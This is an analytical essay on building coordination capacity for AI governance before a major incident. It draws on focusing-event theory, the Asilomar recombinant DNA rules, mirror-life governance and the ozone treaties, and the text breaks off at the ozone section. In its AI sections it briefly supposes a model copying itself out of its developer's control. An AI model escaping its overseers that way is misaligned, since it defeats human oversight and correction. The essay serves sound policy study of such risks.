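# Building coordination capacity before focusing events: AI governance under deep uncertainty about failure modes

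## What focusing events do, and why AI governance may not be able to wait for one

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and international arrangements used to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of this work aims at prevention, as when researchers test models before release or companies restrict how customers may use them. Much less of it concerns the days after prevention has failed, when a developer, a regulator, a cloud provider and perhaps several governments must act together, possibly for the first time. Coordination capacity is their ability to notify one another, understand one another and act together at that point.

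In other dangerous fields, governments have often built coordination capacity only after a disaster showed them what they lacked. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) doubts that AI governance can wait for one. He argues that regulators, infrastructure operators and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) need working arrangements before the first major shock, even though they cannot agree on what it will look like. Whether this is right depends partly on how disasters affect policy, which political scientists have studied for forty years.

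### Problems, solutions and politics

Political scientists call this kind of disaster a focusing event, a term that Thomas Birkland's 1997 book made standard. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, sets three conditions: the event does or could do harm, it falls on a particular community, and the public learns of it at almost the same time as people in power. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later survey, adds that such events are sudden and rare. The timing matters because officials are usually the first to see a problem that shows up as a slow change in a statistic, and can choose how to present it, but they have no such head start with an earthquake.

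Attention to a problem is not enough to produce a law. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, asks why only some problems reach government agendas, and why some policies that get that far still fail. The most widely used answer is a model that the American political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984, based on his study of the US federal government. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe the model as three streams of activity that run separately, in no fixed order.

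Problems make up one stream. Policymakers could attend to a very long list of problems but take only a few seriously, and which ones they choose has little to do with any objective measure of importance. A focusing event can push a problem up the list, but on a crowded agenda the problem may not stay there unless the event confirms a worry people already had.

Solutions develop elsewhere, and far more slowly than attention shifts. Academics, congressional staff, budget officials and analysts at interest groups circulate proposals, criticise them and cut them down until they look technically feasible, affordable and tolerable to specialists, voters and elected officials. Kingdon calls this "softening", and it can take years, so people who want a policy have to prepare it before anyone asks for it.

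The remaining stream, politics, supplies the motive and the opportunity to act, through a swing in the national mood, pressure from interest groups or a change of government. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide, but most windows close before anyone uses them. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a window as an often fleeting chance to join the streams. They assign that job to "policy entrepreneurs", people who spend time, energy and money promoting a change.

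So a disaster mostly creates demand for policies that somebody has already drafted. If a serious AI accident happened next month, legislators would turn to the bills and protocols already in circulation, whether or not they fitted the accident. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 journal articles that applied Kingdon's model between 2014 and 2022, and they repeat an earlier reviewer's complaint that researchers use its vocabulary without agreeing on definitions. The model describes well how change can come about, but it is poor at predicting when change will happen.

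### Earthquakes and hurricanes

In *After Disaster*, Birkland looked for evidence on the part of the model about events by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why only some of them change political agendas. The underlying model treats attention to a disaster as the joint effect of media coverage, deaths and damage, geographical scope, the number of groups that speak up, and those groups' attitude to existing policy.

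Congressional testimony on earthquakes differed from testimony on hurricanes. When witnesses discussed a particular earthquake, their most common subject was disaster relief. When they discussed earthquakes in general, their most common subject was the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal programme to limit damage in advance. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief in both cases. So in quiet years, earthquake specialists still had a preventive policy to defend and improve, while hurricane specialists had nothing comparable.

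The laws followed the same pattern. After the 1933 Long Beach earthquake, California passed the Field Act, which required stronger school buildings. The 1971 San Fernando earthquake led to laws on mapping fault zones and protecting hospitals, and the earthquakes of 1989 and 1994 led to further mapping and retrofitting. Birkland even links two 1986 state laws to the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. He found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much. The federal government did not create a programme for wind hazards until 2004, twenty-seven years after its earthquake programme.

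Birkland's main explanation is an organised policy community, meaning the specialists, officials and groups who follow a subject between crises. Seismologists and structural engineers had societies, research money and allies in government, and they pressed for a national programme for years. Nobody did this on the same scale for hurricanes. Few potential victims of natural disasters organise to lobby before the event, so experts have to do it instead.

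Industrial accidents bring more groups into the policy debate. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied accidents alongside natural disasters and found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues in their field, and that groups then tried either to widen the issue or to contain it. After the Exxon Valdez tanker ran aground off Alaska in 1989, many groups mobilised, and the parties argued over whether to blame a drunken captain, government interference or an act of God. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Far fewer groups mobilised after a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996, which Birkland attributes to the airline having few allies.

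The comparison between earthquakes and hurricanes cannot show how much the experts mattered, because the two hazards also differ in other ways. Earthquakes come without warning and so cause more dread. The large American ones have struck mostly in one state, while hurricane damage is more spread out. Engineers can reduce earthquake losses by strengthening buildings, but reducing hurricane losses often means restricting where people can build. Birkland lists all these differences, and two hazards are too few to separate their effects. Still, the Mexico City episode fits well with the view that experts mattered, since Californians had no damage of their own to react to.

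### Do disasters produce institutions?

The belief that disasters lead to reform is prone to selection bias. Anyone who starts from a well-known safety law and works backwards will usually find a disaster behind it, but this method misses the disasters that led to no reform. Birkland's list of Californian earthquake laws has this defect if read alone, because it includes only laws that passed.

The 1906 San Francisco earthquake and the fires that followed destroyed much of the city but did little to produce legislation. Local boosters responded by playing down the danger. The first state laws on Birkland's list date from 1933, twenty-seven years later and after another earthquake. The 1906 disaster did prompt scientists to found the Seismological Society of America that year, and the society later became part of the community that kept earthquakes on the agenda.

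To avoid this problem, researchers have to start from the disasters, including the forgotten ones. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) did this for 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They measured how many natural hazards struck each country between 2007 and 2011 and how severe these were in deaths, people affected and economic losses, all relative to that country's own history. They compared these measures with changes in disaster policy, which governments had graded from 1 to 5 on 22 activities under a United Nations agreement. Harder-hit countries did not improve their policies more. The correlation was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative.

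Results varied widely between countries. Chile and Japan are both rich and went through hazards of similar severity by their own standards, but Chile's average score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed. The size of the shock therefore does not explain the difference between them.

The study has several limits. Governments graded themselves, and Nohrstedt and colleagues checked the grades against other evidence for only two countries. The follow-up lasted about four years, too short to capture a slow treaty or a long court case. Countries that have lived with floods and storms for centuries may also have made the easy reforms already, which would not be true of the first large accident with a new technology. In one comparison, preparedness measures did change more after events with greater economic losses, although the result depended on the historical baseline. The finding still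 makes it unsafe to count on a disaster to produce institutions, but it does not show that disasters never do.

A disaster can also hold attention for years and still push policy the wrong way. *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (Birkland, 2009) makes this case about the attacks of September 11, 2001. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had coped reasonably well, given the scale, and the evident failures were in intelligence and immigration control. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into a new Department of Homeland Security and took away its preparedness work. The agency's efforts to limit damage from natural hazards, which the Bush administration had begun to cut before the attacks, declined further.

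Birkland grants that Hurricane Katrina, which hit New Orleans in 2005, might have overwhelmed any agency, even FEMA in its earlier, better form. Congress gave FEMA back its preparedness functions in 2006. Federal officials then began replacing the national response plan, with almost no input from the state and local managers who had used it.

### Two kinds of ignorance

People planning for AI work under deep uncertainty, whereas earthquake planners know what kind of event they are preparing for. In *Managing deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel defines deep uncertainty as a state in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, and how much the outcomes matter.

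People preparing institutions may lack two different kinds of knowledge. Without a record of incidents, they cannot estimate how often things go wrong. If they have no agreed list of failure modes, the particular ways a system can go wrong, they do not know what to watch for or whom to call. A field can lack one but not the other. Doctors, for example, have centuries of epidemics on record but still cannot name the next new disease.

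| Case | Record of incidents | Agreed list of failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | None | None; scientists had conjectures |
| Ozone layer, early 1985 | No clear sign of damage yet | One main mechanism, of disputed size |
| Nuclear power, before Chernobyl in 1986 | Several accidents | Largely, for reactors |
| Infectious disease, before the 2005 rules | Very long | For known diseases only |
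| Finance, before 2008 | Long record of bank failures | None for how losses would spread through newer markets |
| Frontier AI, early 2026 | Short and unrepresentative | Several rival lists |

Only the geneticists lacked both as completely as people in AI do, and they were regulating laboratory experiments at a time when a small group of scientists could agree to stop them.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes both gaps in AI. Many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to collect the incidents that drew publicity, which may be neither the most likely nor the most severe. Several lists of AI risks also exist, but Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Koessler and Schuett, warn that a list without data behind it can look more complete than it is.

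Without a record of failures and a fair idea of how they happen, regulators can't set numerical limits on risk like those in aviation and nuclear power. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger stronger safeguards when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. These thresholds are only a proxy for risk, and they leave out much of what determines whether harm follows, such as who is trying to misuse the model.

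### Why AI may be harder

Mengesha gives three reasons why AI governance faces a worse version of the coordination problem than nuclear safety or public health did.

A reactor accident belongs to the nuclear regulator and an outbreak to the health ministry, but Mengesha's examples for AI blur these categories and do not belong to any one agency. A cyberattack might disable the biosafety controls of a research laboratory. A model might copy itself out of its developer's control and then prove unable to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation is. Psychological harm might build up slowly among vulnerable users, which would not count as a focusing event because it is not sudden.

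AI governance also has less opportunity to learn from experience. The older regimes improved by handling a series of real emergencies. Mengesha expects AI incidents to grow more severe while the time for responding shrinks. In that case, institutions can't rely on learning from early mistakes, because those mistakes would do too much harm or come too fast.

Finally, people must build coordination capacity before the event. Nuclear and health authorities developed trust and compatible procedures over decades of practice, usually after a disaster prompted them to start. Mengesha argues that AI institutions need to develop similar trust and procedures without a disaster, a settled view of the threat, or accumulated incident data.

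These reasons are not equally strong. Blurred categories are a real obstacle, but other fields face them too. Bank supervisors before 2008, for example, also faced losses that crossed agency boundaries. The point about learning is a forecast. If the first AI incidents turn out to be frequent and small, institutions can learn from them in the old way, and the incidents of summer 2026 offer some early evidence on that. The need to build early follows if the forecast is right, so it is not really a separate reason.

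One objection is that legislators who act before any event, with no agreed failure modes, might do worse than Congress did after September 11, when it knew exactly what had happened and still reorganised the wrong agency. Mengesha's answer borrows from Robust Decision Making, a method in which planners test a strategy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails, without first agreeing on which future is likely. Ziosi and colleagues note that the method's suitability for frontier AI remains largely untested. A simpler answer is to build first whatever depends least on knowing the failure mode, which requires separating coordination capacity into its components.

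### The parts of coordination capacity

Mengesha finds similar components in the regimes for nuclear safety, disease and critical infrastructure, and they come down to five.

- **Duties.** Someone has promised in advance to notify others, and within a set time. The International Health Regulations bind states in this way. A promise of this kind, made before a crisis and conditional on a stated event, is a precommitment.
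- **Vocabulary.** People in different organisations use the same words for the same severity. The International Atomic Energy Agency's event scale lets officials abroad grasp how bad a nuclear accident is without negotiating terms in the middle of it.
- **Venues.** The parties already have a place to meet. In the United States, designated agencies convene the owners and operators of each sector of critical infrastructure.
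- **Triggers.** The parties have agreed on a condition that obliges someone to notify or act once it is met.
- **Practice.** People have rehearsed, in tabletop exercises if they have had no real emergencies.

Coordination mechanisms differ in how much people need to know in advance to set them up. A venue or a phone number that someone answers at night is useful in nearly any emergency. A severity scale requires some idea of the possible harms, but not of their cause. Triggers are the hardest to design because whoever writes one must specify the warning sign beforehand. They are also what frontier developers have worked on most. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set capability levels at which they must strengthen safeguards or hold back a model. But these are internal rules, mostly organized by type of hazard, and a company can follow its own rules fully without regulators or rivals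 knowing what it will do next. Mengesha found no shared vocabulary for failures that cross domains, no agreed path for escalating them, and no common knowledge of how the main actors would behave once their internal triggers were met. Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans to address this.

Incentives explain much of the neglect. Everyone benefits a little from a system that can absorb a shock, but the cost falls on the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby for emergencies. Executives may also prefer vague plans, since a published trigger limits their options with competitors and regulators. A focusing event temporarily changes these incentives by creating public demand. Without one, the motive has to come from elsewhere, and the history of earthquake policy suggests that an organised body of experts can sometimes provide it.

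The historical cases and the recent AI cases can be compared using five questions: what people knew beforehand, what capacity they had built, what event occurred, how that capacity performed, and what changed afterwards. Asking what people had built before asking what they reformed separates the use of existing capacity from the creation of new capacity, which accounts of disasters tend to conflate. In the case of recombinant DNA, the accident that scientists feared never happened. A case like this can show that people are able to agree early, but not whether their agreement would have held in an emergency.

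## Recombinant DNA, where scientists agreed rules before any accident

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice a gene from one species into the cells of another. The usual method starts with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome. A researcher cuts the loop open, joins foreign DNA to it and puts the resulting recombinant DNA into a bacterium, which copies it every time the cell divides. Recombinant DNA had harmed no one, but much of this work used *Escherichia coli*, a species with many strains that live in the human gut, and nobody could predict what a new gene might do there.

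### From a conference vote to a pause

The worry began in 1971, when the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. A microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work.

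By June 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier. When the biochemist Herbert Boyer described it at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire, two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss hazards. The next morning, in about half an hour, the scientists still there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. They also voted to publish their letter, which appeared in *Science* that September.

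The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its answer in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which became known as the Berg letter, asked scientists everywhere to join the committee's members in putting off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Its members admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

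The request had no legal force and many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Compliance was easier because Berg's committee had asked for little. Biologists could see at once whether an experiment was on the list, could continue all other work, and knew that a meeting within months would reconsider the pause.

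### Three and a half days at Asilomar

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the guests, about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, warned the audience that if it could not agree, there was no one else to turn to.

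Agreement did not come easily. One working group proposed detailed restrictions on plasmid research, and Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of its members had experience of handling organisms that could cause one. They admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the pause lifted without the restrictions. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what courts and regulators might do to a laboratory that caused an outbreak. In Fredrickson's account, this alarmed the scientists and made them more determined to settle the rules themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and at the end of the next morning only four or five people voted against it.

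Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, contributed the idea that did most to let blocked research go ahead. Laboratories already used airflow, cabinets and careful habits to keep germs in. Brenner pressed for biological containment as well, which meant working with bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The day after the conference closed, the new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

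### Matching barriers to estimated risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) argued in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They expected the first estimates to be "difficult and intuitive", so they wanted protection to start high and change as knowledge improved. The conference deferred a few experiments that looked too dangerous for any available laboratory, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

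In June 1976, NIH turned the principle into detailed guidelines. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, describes two scales that researchers had to use together. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was the ordinary practice of a microbiology laboratory, P2 added special equipment such as safety cabinets, P3 also required lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, and P4 was an isolated facility where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, EK2 used a weakened version that had passed laboratory tests of its inability to survive elsewhere, and EK3 used an EK2 strain that had also been tested in animals or people.

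The most uncertain experiments were "shotgun" ones, in which a researcher cut up all of an organism's DNA and cloned the fragments without knowing what they contained. The guidelines sorted these experiments mainly by where the DNA came from.

| Source of DNA in a shotgun experiment | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
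| Cold-blooded vertebrates, embryonic tissue | P2 with EK1 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

A researcher who wanted to study a chicken gene first had to check the list of deferred experiments, which covered dangerous pathogens, potent toxins, the release of altered organisms into the environment and a few other categories. Chicken DNA was not on it. If the researcher could not isolate the gene beforehand, the work was a shotgun experiment on bird DNA and needed P3, a low-pressure laboratory, and EK2, one of the few weakened systems that NIH had certified by January 1977. If the researcher could first purify the gene to 99 per cent and show that the sample held no harmful genes, the requirement fell by one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. After a shotgun experiment, work on a single clone could continue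 at P2 and EK1 once the researcher had characterised it rigorously and found nothing harmful.

Researchers had to estimate the hazard in their grant applications, and a university committee certified the facilities. NIH's scientific reviewers then checked the researcher's judgement. Laboratories also needed emergency plans and had to report accidents and serious illnesses among staff. Only these last requirements covered what to do once something had gone wrong, and they were limited. Nobody had worked out how hospitals, local officials and foreign governments would respond to an outbreak together.

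Scientists could accept this design without agreeing on what the danger was. One biologist might fear a hidden tumour virus and another a toxin, but both could accept that monkey DNA deserved more caution than plant DNA. They could also accept the same remedy, because nearly all the harms they imagined required the organism to infect a worker or escape the laboratory. Barriers to infection and escape also protected against harms nobody had thought of. It is less clear that AI harms share such a step. A model that copies itself out of its developer's control has to pass through one, but a model can also slowly harm vulnerable users through ordinary, permitted use.

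### How the rules loosened

The advisory committee began as 14 scientists. In 1976, at its own suggestion, it added a professor of government and a bioethicist. In 1978 it grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment, public health or a related field. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by Talbot, an NIH official, describes the committee through the revisions.

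The main evidence for relaxing the rules came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH published a first draft of new rules that September and a second in July 1978, which it mailed to more than 2,500 people. The final version, published in December 1978, lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the safest kinds.

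Some of this evidence had been available much earlier. Anderson and a colleague had told the Asilomar meeting about experiments showing a low risk that K-12 would pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such points. So NIH adopted strict interim rules within a day of the conference, and researchers waited almost four years for NIH to relax them substantially. In the 1976 guidelines, NIH had promised a review every year but included no procedure for making changes. Under the 1978 version, anyone could propose a change, NIH published the proposal at least thirty days before an open committee meeting, and an official decided after the committee had voted. From then on, NIH amended the rules about every three months.

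### Why it worked

The molecular biologists who saw the danger were also the ones who had to pause their experiments. They attended the same meetings, reviewed one another's grant applications and depended on one another's good opinion, so it would have been hard to break the pause unnoticed. In Kingdon's terms, they supplied both the problem and the solution, and they needed little from politics because they could start the pause without a law.

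The guidelines were not legislation, but federal agencies could enforce them on any researcher who took federal funds (Congressional Research Service, 1982). They did not bind private companies that took no federal money. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of them meant to cover these companies, but none reached a vote of either full chamber. Most companies complied anyway, and by 1983 fifty-one had registered their safety committees with NIH. But NIH opened its formal route for voluntary compliance only in January 1980, after the rules had become much lighter, so this is weak evidence that companies would have accepted rules that were expensive to follow.

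In 1975 there was hardly any industry to object. Berg and colleagues noted in the conference statement that the technique had no practical application yet, and the list of participants includes only a handful of people from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Pausing set a laboratory back some months on a few lines of research. Frontier AI developers are in nearly the opposite position, since they are companies with paying customers and close rivals that rely more on investors than on public grants. Of the conditions that helped the biologists, AI comes closest to sharing the small expert community.

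### Objections and replies

Critics at the time said interested parties were regulating themselves. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent the Asilomar meeting an open letter arguing that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's objection that NIH would be policing research it also paid for. NIH answered with open meetings, published records and, eventually, lay members. Fredrickson, then its director, feared that laypeople would not understand the science but later decided that they had eased the political tension.

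In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. Outsiders could evidently reach the same conclusion as the experts, although they were judging rules the experts had already written. The fullest accounts of the episode also come from people who helped run it, including Fredrickson, Talbot and Singer.

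Another complaint is that the scientists defined the problem too narrowly. The conference statement deals with accidents and doesn't address weapons or whether people should alter human genes. Some opponents rejected the research altogether as an attempt to upset the order of nature, and no level of containment could have satisfied them. A 1972 treaty already covered biological weapons, and it is hard to believe that 150 biologists could have settled the ethics of genetic engineering in three and a half days. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, but it left those questions to others.

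Many biologists came to think they had exaggerated the risk. Talbot wrote that ten years of experiments and millions of clones had revealed no actual hazard. This is evidence against the original estimates, but it does not make the caution unreasonable in 1975, when nobody had the data. The absence of disasters is also weak evidence that the rules worked, since there may have been little to prevent.

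### Mirror life

Scientists returned to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025, this time with biological weapons, artificial intelligence and synthetic cells on the agenda. Two months earlier, another group of biologists had followed the Berg letter's example by warning about mirror life. The molecules of life have a handedness. DNA twists to the right, for example, and proteins consist of left-handed building blocks. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such versions. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) explains that immune systems, predators and most medicines are tuned to molecules of the normal handedness, so a mirror bacterium might evade them all and spread irreversibly.

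The warning came with a 299-page technical report. Its authors asked scientists to stop working towards mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for such work (American Association of Immunologists [AAI], 2025). In 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded almost $4 million to two projects to design and build mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Some of those who signed the warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. They told The Biologist, in *Danger in the mirror*, that they believed nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

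The biologists of 1974 paused so that they could resume with safeguards, whereas most of the current effort on mirror life aims to ensure that nobody ever makes a mirror organism. Graded containment helps little if a single escape could be irreversible. Abstaining is easy for now, because no one has a product or a finished organism to give up, but it has to last for decades in every country. It is also not obvious where research should stop, because mirror molecules are promising as medicines. A National Academies workshop in September 2025 therefore discussed how to govern the technical milestones on the way to a self-sufficient mirror bacterium. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found that preventing mirror life was proving harder than the near-unanimous opposition to it would suggest.

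By late 2026 the effort had produced many meetings and proposals but few commitments from governments. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimated that the first mirror organism was perhaps ten to thirty years away and described the policy discussion as still emerging. An international working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is drafting recommendations on where to place limits. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want the United States to begin work on legislation and treaties alongside other measures, because laws and treaties take a long time. Governments took a similar approach to protecting the ozone layer, agreeing a framework treaty before the evidence was settled.

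## The ozone treaties, where a framework came before settled evidence

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and harm crops. In 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them to study the layer and keep talking. In 1987 they signed a protocol that cut production of the chemicals they suspected of destroying it. Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, they were dealing with large companies that had products to sell.

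### From a hypothesis to a treaty

The chemicals suspected of destroying ozone were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), invented in the 1930s. They are stable, non-toxic and non-flammable, so manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and many other products. In 1973 two scientists at the University of Michigan worked out that chlorine in the upper atmosphere could set off a chain reaction that destroyed ozone for decades, though they knew of no large source of chlorine there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a source. CFCs are too stable to break down near the ground, so they drift upwards until radiation splits them and releases their chlorine.

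Evidence remained thin for more than a decade. Benedick (2005) recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that when he became chief US negotiator, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions, and the predictions changed each time scientists refined the models.

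In March 1985 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) brought governments to Vienna to agree a convention and, if possible, a protocol limiting CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries were among those that wanted limits, but the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union did not. The delegates adopted the convention on 22 March without a protocol. In a resolution printed in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985), they also asked UNEP to reconvene the working group on CFCs, called for a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and authorised a treaty conference "if possible in 1987".

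Eight weeks later, on 16 May, the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over its Halley Bay station was about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. No model had predicted this. The British team had hesitated to publish such a strange result, and American and Japanese satellites had given no warning because engineers had programmed their computers to reject readings so far below the expected range. Formal negotiations on a protocol opened in December 1986, and governments signed it in Montreal on 16 September 1987.

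### A convention without cuts

*The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, required no cuts in CFCs. Article 2 committed governments to cooperate, and to adopt controls "should it be found" that some activity was harming the ozone layer or was likely to. Article 3 covered joint research and monitoring, and Articles 4 and 5 covered the exchange of information. Article 6 created a regular conference of the parties (the governments that had joined), and Article 8 let that conference adopt protocols if the parties had received the text at least six months earlier.

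IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that many people were disappointed. The convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after Montreal, so the negotiators met under the authority of the resolution. EARTH Magazine's *Montreal Protocol Signed* credits that resolution with making quick action possible once the hole was known. This is plausible, since a working group, a half-finished draft and a target date already existed by then.

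Scientists were meanwhile preparing a shared account of the evidence. In the early 1980s six bodies, including NASA, the European Community and the British government, had each commissioned an ozone report. Robert Watson, a British atmospheric chemist at NASA, told the sociologist Reiner Grundmann that industry dwelt on the differences between the reports. In 1984 NASA and its partners began a single international assessment, and about 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year. Negotiators could then debate policy without first having to settle which report to use. AI governance has not reached that point and still has several rival lists of risks.

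### A protocol that governments could tighten

The Montreal Protocol added limits and a way to change them. Annex A of the original text, published in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), lists five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, with a rating for each one's power to destroy ozone. Under Article 3, a government multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by its rating and adds up the results for each group. For example, a hundred tonnes of CFC-12, rated 1.0, and a hundred tonnes of CFC-113, rated 0.8, come to 180.

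Article 2 froze each country's CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then reduced it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The last cut would happen automatically, so a government that wanted to stop it needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of the parties' consumption.

Article 5 gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ten extra years to comply. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem". Article 4 gave countries a reason to join by banning parties from importing the listed chemicals from countries that stayed out.

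The provisions for revising these limits were more unusual. Article 6 required the parties to review them in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with expert panels starting work at least a year before each review. Article 2(9) then let the parties adjust the limits in four steps:

1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before they meet.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
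3. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, provided that this majority represents at least half of the parties' total consumption.
4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after official notice.

No parliament has to ratify an adjustment, but the procedure covers only chemicals already on the list. Under Article 2(10), the parties must use the amendment procedure in Article 9 of the convention to add a new one, and an amendment binds only the governments that accept it. The consumption test also gave the largest users great weight. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace it with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties.

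The parties first used the procedure in London in June 1990. Suppose a country's weighted CFC consumption in 1986 was 100,000 tonnes. The 1987 text and UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) give it these annual limits:

| Period | Limit agreed in 1987 (tonnes) | Limit agreed in 1990 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1993 to end of 1994 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| 1995 and 1996 | 80,000 | 50,000 |
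| 1997 to mid-1998 | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Mid-1998 to end of 1999 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| From 2000 | 50,000 | 0 |

The London meeting dropped the small cut due in 1993 but required much deeper cuts afterwards. The country's total allowance for the period from mid-1993 to the end of 2000 fell from 525,000 tonnes to 295,000. After that it could consume nothing, whereas the 1987 text would have let it use 50,000 tonnes a year indefinitely. The new limits took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the vote, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). In 1992 the parties used the same procedure to bring the CFC phase-out forward to 1996.

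Eight months is quick for a treaty, and it was fast enough for chemicals that stay in the atmosphere for decades, but it would be too slow to help in an emergency. The ozone treaties are therefore good evidence of how governments can revise rules as they learn, but they provide little evidence about whether the same governments could have handled a crisis that unfolded over a weekend.

### Was the ozone hole the focusing event?

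The ozone hole fits the definition of a focusing event only loosely, although it is usually said to have frightened governments into signing a treaty. Its discovery was sudden, but the ozone losses had grown each spring since about 1979, over a continent with almost no inhabitants, and nobody could point to a victim.

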